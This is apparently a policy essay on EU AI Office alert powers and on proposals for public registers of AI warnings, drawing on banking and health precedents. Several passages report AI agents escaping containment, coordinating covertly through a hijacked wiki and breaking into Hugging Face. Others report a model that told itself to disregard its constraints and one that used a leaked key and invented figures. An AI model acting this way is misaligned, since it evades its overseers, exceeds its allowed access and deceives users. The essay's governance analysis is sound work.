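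1. The members draft an alert, which they may do on their own initiative. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 of the 60.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the reasons for concern, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.
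4. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch any measures. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.
5. If the AI Office decides to launch measures, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. If it decides against them, it closes the alert.

The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so drafting an alert on their own initiative appears to be unpaid work. This might deter busy academics, who would also have to persuade 30 colleagues.

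The Commission's powers are strong. It can demand documents under *Article 91* of the AI Act and test the model under *Article 92*, which specifically mentions tests that follow an alert. The testers can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), they can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they are doing.

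If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under *Article 93* of the AI Act. A developer that refuses risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the Act.

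Article 90 says the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but does not require it to. The AI Office must reach a decision within two weeks, but the procedure does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The same regulation does require reasons in a less important case. If a third of the panel asks the AI Office to obtain information from a developer and the office refuses, it must tell the panel why. A one-sentence amendment could extend that rule to closed alerts.

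### What the office did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public heard of them, according to a July report on Euronext. The Commission could not yet use its powers, and an official said it would see whether to follow up more formally. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used those powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that it questioned dozens of companies.

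On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission's notice of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, refers to the office's "first enforcement actions" but does not mention any qualified alert.

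The demand became public 68 days after the Commission's powers took effect. That is slow for a response to an early warning but fairly normal for a regulator. The August requests may also have covered some of the same issues. California's attorney general, who has no special powers over AI models, had served a subpoena on OpenAI by about the same date.

Another case shows how much the system depends on companies noticing their own incidents. For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell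 whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, because nobody had shown any measurable harm.

The Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the case the first test of the rules, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 55 does make developers assess risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code promise to do so throughout a model's life. But those duties may apply only to models that eventually reach the market. If so, the Commission's powers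 would not cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

The office is also small for its job. It had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the Act. That July, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 to carry out the whole Act. They praised the existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines took up all of the staff's time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. In August 2026 the Commission expanded its enforcement team and opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

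### Weak banks and the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which has supervised the eurozone's largest banks since 2014, has a similar combination of strong powers and wide discretion. Under EU rules on "early intervention", it can step in when a bank breaches its capital requirements or is likely to do so soon. It can order the bank to carry out its recovery plan, remove its managers or appoint a temporary administrator. Unlike the American rules on prompt corrective action, these rules let the ECB decide whether and when to intervene.

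In 2018 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found that the European Central Bank's guidance on early intervention was underdeveloped. The guidance had no objective criteria for deciding that a bank had entered a crisis, and no advice on which powers to use in which situation. The auditors could not establish how well the ECB managed real cases, because it refused to give them many of the documents. Without criteria or documents, outsiders could hardly tell whether the ECB had chosen to wait or had neglected a case.

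The Commission later acknowledged that supervisors rarely used early intervention. They could order many of the same measures under their ordinary powers, with less risk of alarming depositors, so this doesn't prove that they were idle. For example, after an ECB review in 2014 found the Italian bank Carige about €800 million short of capital, the ECB pressed it for years to raise money and sell bad loans. The ECB didn't appoint temporary administrators until January 2019, after most of the board had resigned. The bank stayed open and another bank eventually bought it. Intervening earlier might have cost less, or it might have started a run.

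### The EU's health warnings in early 2020

The EU's system for health threats had fast reporting but little power. National authorities must enter a serious cross-border threat in the Early Warning and Response System within 24 hours of learning about it. The Commission opened an alert in the system about the new coronavirus on 9 January 2020, three weeks before the WHO declared an emergency.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, then published a series of risk assessments. On 14 February it rated the risk to Europe's population as low. A week later Italy discovered that the virus was spreading in Lombardy. The ECDC raised its rating to "moderate to high" on 2 March, and on 12 March it warned of a high risk that hospitals would run out of capacity within weeks. The agency assessed the threat often and in public, but it raised its ratings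 mostly after the outbreak had become visible. It had limited data because countries were testing few people without a link to China.

Neither the ECDC nor the Commission could make a government act on any of this. When Italy asked other EU countries for masks in late February, none initially offered any.

Laws adopted in 2022 let the Commission declare an EU public health emergency without waiting for the WHO, which makes joint purchases of medical supplies easier. The ECDC can now assess each country's preparedness plans, and a government that rejects one of its recommendations must explain why. EU lawmakers have therefore accepted an act-or-explain rule for national governments, but it covers only preparation, not warnings during an outbreak.

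### The case for discretion

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue makes sense because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and an engineer may explain a problem frankly in a meeting but leave the answer to a lawyer after a formal demand.

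A duty to act on every alert could also backfire. If an alert automatically led to a recall, panel members might hesitate to vote for an alert on incomplete evidence, which is usually all they have when a warning is early. The experts' job is to judge risk, and somebody else has to consider how a recall would affect the hospitals and businesses that use the model.

The problem with dialogue is that it has no natural end. Before August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson said the office would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the office's powers began. Dialogue evidently works better when the company knows that further action will follow by a certain date.

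Discretion seems to produce delay, judging by Carige and the AI Office's first months, though neither case is conclusive. To remedy this, the law could set a deadline for ending a dialogue and require the Commission to give written reasons for taking no action, while leaving it free to choose a measure or none. If the reasons contained trade secrets, the Commission could send them to the panel and the AI Board in confidence.

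### The AI Office and the two sample warnings

The AI Office is better at receiving warnings than any of the earlier designs, because companies, experts, employees and users can all send them. It has a deadline for assessing alerts but not incident reports. It also has the broadest powers, at least over released models. Its weak point is answerability. The AI Board hears about measures that the office launches, but the rules do not require anyone to tell it about an alert that the office closes. The European Parliament can question the Commission, but it may not know what to ask. The Act can change only if the Parliament and the member states agree, which makes the arrangement harder to undo, but they can agree quickly. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months.

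If the Commission's powers had already been in force in June 2026, they would probably not have led to a report on 27 June, when OpenAI had found a message board but no serious harm. The capture of the server on 5 July is closer to a "serious cybersecurity breach". If OpenAI had classified it that way, the Code's deadline would have been 10 July, the day before the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems. The AI Office would have had one day to read the report and call OpenAI. The model was not on the market, so barring it from the market would not have prevented the attack.

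Even if 31 experts had voted for a qualified alert on 5 July, the AI Office could have taken until 19 July to decide what to do, and by then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion on its own.

The two weeks matter less for the doubling trend, since time horizons grow by only about 9% in that time. The obstacle is that an alert must concern a particular model, and METR's trend covers many models from several companies. The panel could issue an alert about the newest model and cite the trend as evidence, but it would still have to identify a concrete risk from that model.

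The panel has other ways to raise the subject. According to the European Commission, the panel's special meeting in October also covered AI systems that improve themselves. If three members ask, the chair can arrange a hearing with outside experts, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. The panel's members include Hjalmar Wijk, who has done research at METR.

The Code of Practice also gives the AI Office information that METR lacks. Each signatory must estimate when it expects its models to exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. If three developers each moved their date six months earlier, the AI Office could see the shift before any of those models existed. Someone would have to compare the estimates, and the Code's drafters proposed a foresight unit that could do it.

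## Public registers of warnings

The EU's AI Office can close an alert from its own experts without anyone outside the office finding out. A public register would prevent this by listing each warning with its source, its date, the official or company that has to answer it, and the answer. If no answer came by the deadline, journalists, legislators and competitors could see that it was missing.

No full register of this kind exists for AI, and nobody seems to have proposed one with all of these parts. Several projects have some of them, but most record harm that has already happened. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in March, a list of past harms might include the incident, while a register of warnings would include the letter in which a researcher predicted it in January and the company's reply. The register would include such a letter even if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

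The closest working example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, so it sends recommendations to those who can. It publishes each one with a status, such as "Open—Await Response". The transportation secretary must answer within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. However, most of these recommendations follow an accident, so they can only help prevent later ones.

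### Databases of past harm

The best-known public list for AI is the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems. A nonprofit runs it, and anyone can submit a report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that draws on clusters of news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD separates incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Users can filter the monitor to show only hazards, and the result is the closest thing to a public list of AI warnings. But the OECD does not assign hazards to anyone, so no one has to respond to them.

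Both databases depend heavily on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. No news monitor could have picked up the message board that OpenAI's agents had in June 2026 until somebody outside the company heard of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses in AI. It also points out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which a register would have to decide before counting incidents.

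A public list is still useful. Hoefer argues that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, while a collection of them starts to reveal patterns. Yet according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any response that outsiders can observe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national policies, comes close to checking whether reports get a response. Its criteria include whether a country has published official records of handling specific incidents since 2024, and whether incidents in the public databases have received an official response. But the assessment grades countries, so it would not show which official ignored which report.

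### OpenAI's misalignment reports

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done on the German wiki and promised a public reporting framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to authorities, not the public.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of models acting against their developer's intentions. In one, a model added instructions to its summaries of its own work, including some to disregard its constraints. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, used one, and made up the earnings figures it still could not find.

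Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. They publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that security and legal obligations can delay the details, and that employees can take a failed disclosure request to senior leadership.

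These deadlines are short, and OpenAI says it favours publishing even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. But the company chooses what to publish, and the reports on its page aren't addressed to anyone. The same announcement contained a much larger warning, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. That warning could have been meant for the White House, rival companies or OpenAI's own board. A register would have made OpenAI pick one, so everyone would have known who was expected to respond.

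### One report, many recipients

People who find a flaw in an AI model often have too many places to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports. Someone who discovers a trick that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, because recipients do not normally pass reports on.

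FLARE-AI is a form that can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system, in which coordination centres route reports by tag. Meta might subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to all reports about cybersecurity.

Either system would get a warning to more of the right people, but each recipient can leave the reply to the others. The sender or the coordination centre could name one recipient who has to answer and send the rest a copy.

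### Clarke and Eddy's national warning office

A register open to everybody would attract many bad warnings, so its keeper would need a way to rank them. Richard Clarke, who ran the White House's counterterrorism group in 2001, and R. P. Eddy, another former White House official, proposed one in their book *Warnings* (2017). They studied disasters that an expert had predicted in vain, including the flooding of New Orleans and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and looked for common features.

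Clarke and Eddy's method is to examine the warning, the person who gives it, the people who would have to act, and the critics. A warning deserves more attention if it comes from a proven expert who argues from data. It also deserves more if critics attack the expert personally, or ask for certainty, without producing data of their own. Decision-makers tend to reject a danger because nothing like it has happened before, which Clarke and Eddy call "initial occurrence syndrome", or because responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels it is theirs. Clarke and Eddy proposed a small national warning office in the White House to look for neglected experts and test their claims.

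The book's weakness is its choice of cases. Nearly all the experts in its historical half were right, so it cannot show how many people with the same expertise, data and hostile critics were wrong. A keeper could use the method to decide what to read first, but not to estimate how likely a danger is. METR's doubling trend would do well on expertise and data. But its critics have data too, as Naam's comparison with companies' internal figures shows, so a keeper using the method would read both.

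### An entry for the doubling trend

An entry on METR's trend might look like this. The dates and the addressee are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | The length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Source | METR, a nonprofit evaluator |
| Date of entry | 1 December 2026 |
| Addressee | The chair of the Super Intelligence Force |
| Possible harm | AI systems need less human help to do damage, and AI research speeds up |
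| Evidence against | Companies' internal data suggest much shorter horizons in ordinary work |
| Question | Who will track this trend, and at what horizon will the government act? |
| Reply due | 1 March 2027 |
| Reply | None so far |

METR published its findings for everyone, so the keeper would have to choose the addressee. That is the hardest part of the entry to fill in, and it gives the keeper real influence, because a warning sent to the wrong official will get only a polite reply. The question matters almost as much, since an official can answer a bare statistic with "noted" but would find it harder to answer this question that way. The register would have served its purpose even if the chair replied that the government sees no reason to act at any horizon.

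Under current law, the chair would not have to reply. A private group could start such a register now, but only a legislature could require the addressees to reply.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU has run a similar system for financial dangers since 2010. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together central bank governors and financial supervisors under the president of the European Central Bank. It can issue warnings, which describe a danger, and recommendations, which also ask for specific action by a deadline, but it cannot give orders to banks or governments.

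The act-or-explain rule applies only to recommendations. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the addressee of a recommendation must tell the European Parliament, the member states' governments, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and must "substantiate any inaction". If the ESRB finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the governments. The addressee of a warning has no such duty, though it has a right to publish its views if the warning is public.

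In September 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about their housing markets. HOFINET's *European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings* records that the warnings went to the relevant ministers and concerned household debt, mortgage growth and house prices. According to Financial Forum, the board published the warnings on 28 November, together with responses. The ESRB (2019) later reviewed what each country had done.

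| Country | Main steps by early 2019 | The ESRB's view |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Gave regulators power to limit mortgages, then issued non-binding lending standards | Seemed sufficient |
| Belgium | Made banks hold more capital against mortgages | Not sufficient; no limits on borrowers |
| Denmark | Tightened rules for heavily indebted buyers and raised bank capital | More might be needed |
| Finland | Lowered the maximum loan for most buyers and raised bank capital | Still lacked power to limit loans by income |
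| Luxembourg | Raised bank capital; a bill on mortgage limits had been in parliament since December 2017 | Still lacked power to limit mortgages |
| Netherlands | Lowered the maximum loan from 102% to 100% of a home's value | Too loose |
| Sweden | Made heavily indebted borrowers repay faster | Needed changes outside financial regulation, such as in taxes |
| United Kingdom | Raised bank capital and kept testing banks against a housing crash | Banks seemed resilient |

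Every country took some action, but not all of it was because of the warnings. The Dutch reduction followed a timetable set in 2012, and Austria was already discussing lending standards. In 2015, the Dutch Financial Stability Committee had recommended a limit of 90%, which the finance ministry did not adopt. Dutch law had no "act or explain" rule for such recommendations, so the ministry did not have to say why.

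The board then escalated in September 2019, sending recommendations to the six countries with unaddressed risks and warnings to five others (Canepa 2019, *EU watchdog sounds alarm bell on housing market in 11 countries*). Luxembourg's parliament passed its long-delayed law that December. Austria, which had satisfied the board in 2019, received a recommendation in early 2022 and introduced binding limits that August. Both governments had been working on the subject for years, so the recommendations may only have sped them up, but a register can't be expected to do much more than that.

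Three years passed between a warning that ministers could ignore and a recommendation they had to answer. That delay is acceptable for house prices, but at METR's doubling rate, AI time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in three years. An AI register would therefore need to require an answer to the first warning.

### IndyMac and the danger of publicity

A public warning can cause the event it describes. In late June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer released a letter to regulators warning that IndyMac, a large Californian mortgage lender, was at risk of collapse. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, roughly 7% of all deposits. The bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed it on 11 July. The regulator's director, John Reich, blamed Schumer for the run.

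But IndyMac was already failing. Its parent company had lost about $615 million in 2007 and another $184 million in the first quarter of 2008. The bank had made many loans without properly checking borrowers' incomes, and it was stuck with them when investors stopped buying such loans. The Treasury's inspector general concluded that the withdrawals affected when the bank failed, but that the underlying cause was its managers' unsafe practices. The inspector general also found that the regulator had let IndyMac count $18 million that arrived in May as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top capital category. Depositors who relied on the official figures were worse informed than those who read the senator's letter.

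Publishing a warning about an AI model is more like publishing an unfixed software flaw, which shows attackers where to look, than like publishing a warning about a bank. Runs are a special danger for banks because a sound bank can fail if enough people believe it will, whereas an AI model does not become more dangerous when its customers leave.

### A pandemic warning that nobody had to answer

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group set up by the WHO and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019. It warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The board's members included Anthony Fauci, the leading American official on infectious diseases, and George Gao, who ran China's disease control centre. The report called for seven actions and listed the progress the board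 wanted by September 2020.

The report was public and prominent, and it came out four and a half months before the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19. But its main appeals were to groups such as heads of government and donors, and no particular minister had to reply. If a register had given each health minister 90 days from publication to reply, the answers would have been due on 17 December 2019, two weeks before Wuhan's health authority posted its notice.

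Those answers might have been wrong. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by American and British research groups, put the United States first in the world for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. Both health ministries could have cited it in good faith and done nothing more. A duty to answer guarantees a reply, but the quality of the reply depends on how well the official understands the problem. Still, the reply would have been on record, and somebody could have responded by asking how many test kits the country could make in a month.

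### Delayed and partly sealed entries

Some AI warnings are too dangerous to publish in full. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, an entry naming the model and the method would help people who want to make one. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold details, but a company may fairly object to having its unreleased research published because a competitor filed a complaint.

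Security researchers already have a partial remedy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker it had notified, which product was affected, and when the 90 days would end. This lets customers know about the deadline while giving attackers very little information.

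A register of AI warnings could work the same way. On the first day, it would show the date, addressee, general type of danger and deadline. The rest would be sealed, but the addressee and an overseer, such as a legislative committee, would get the full text. The overseer could check that the secrecy protected the public and not just somebody's reputation. The seal would expire on a fixed date unless the overseer renewed it. The ESRB's rules provide part of this arrangement by requiring that even unpublished warnings go to the European Parliament in confidence.

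Sealing a company's name would be less effective. There are so few frontier developers that readers would guess at the name, and innocent developers would also come under suspicion.

Too many warnings could also tire readers. From 2002 to 2011 the United States had a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle of the five colours, so it gave people little reason to change their behaviour from day to day. Even with screening, most entries in a register could be false alarms. Suppose it received 400 warnings a year, of which four were real, and its keeper published 90% of the real ones and 5% of the others. Readers would see about 3.6 real warnings and 20 false ones, so more than four in five entries would be false alarms. Officials could answer 24 entries a year without much trouble, but the larger worry is that they would get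 used to giving every entry the same reply.

### The register and the incident warning

A register would accept warnings from anyone, which none of the reporting laws does as fully, but it would not oblige a company to submit one. This gap matters less for trends, which outsiders can measure, than for what happens inside a laboratory. Whether warnings were assessed would depend on the deadline for replies, and the keeper would have no power to stop anything. The design is mainly meant to provide answerability, and it would do this better than California's annual summary, which is anonymous, or FSOC's annual reports, where one danger is easily overlooked among many. The register could also last, since a private one would not need a president's approval and anyone could copy its entries. But a private keeper could not compel replies, and a government that ran the register could close it.

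OpenAI's own framework did not yet exist in the summer of 2026, but it gives a rough idea of what publicity might have done then. If an employee had flagged the message board on 27 June, six business days would have ended on 7 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and 12 on 15 July. If somebody had flagged the captured server on 5 July, the same periods would have ended on 13 July and on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public anyway.

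Even a public report on 15 July, too late to prevent the break-in, would have helped. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack the next day, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Its staff could have read that OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission and coordinating through a hidden message board, and would have had an obvious company to call. The confidential designs could have helped in this way only if an official had thought to tell Hugging Face. The technical details of the server flaw would have had to stay sealed until its maker had fixed it.

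With a full register, Hugging Face could also have filed its own warning on 16 July, asking every developer that ran agents whether the ones in the warning were theirs. A preparedness office could have sent the same question, but a public register would have shown everyone which developers had not replied.
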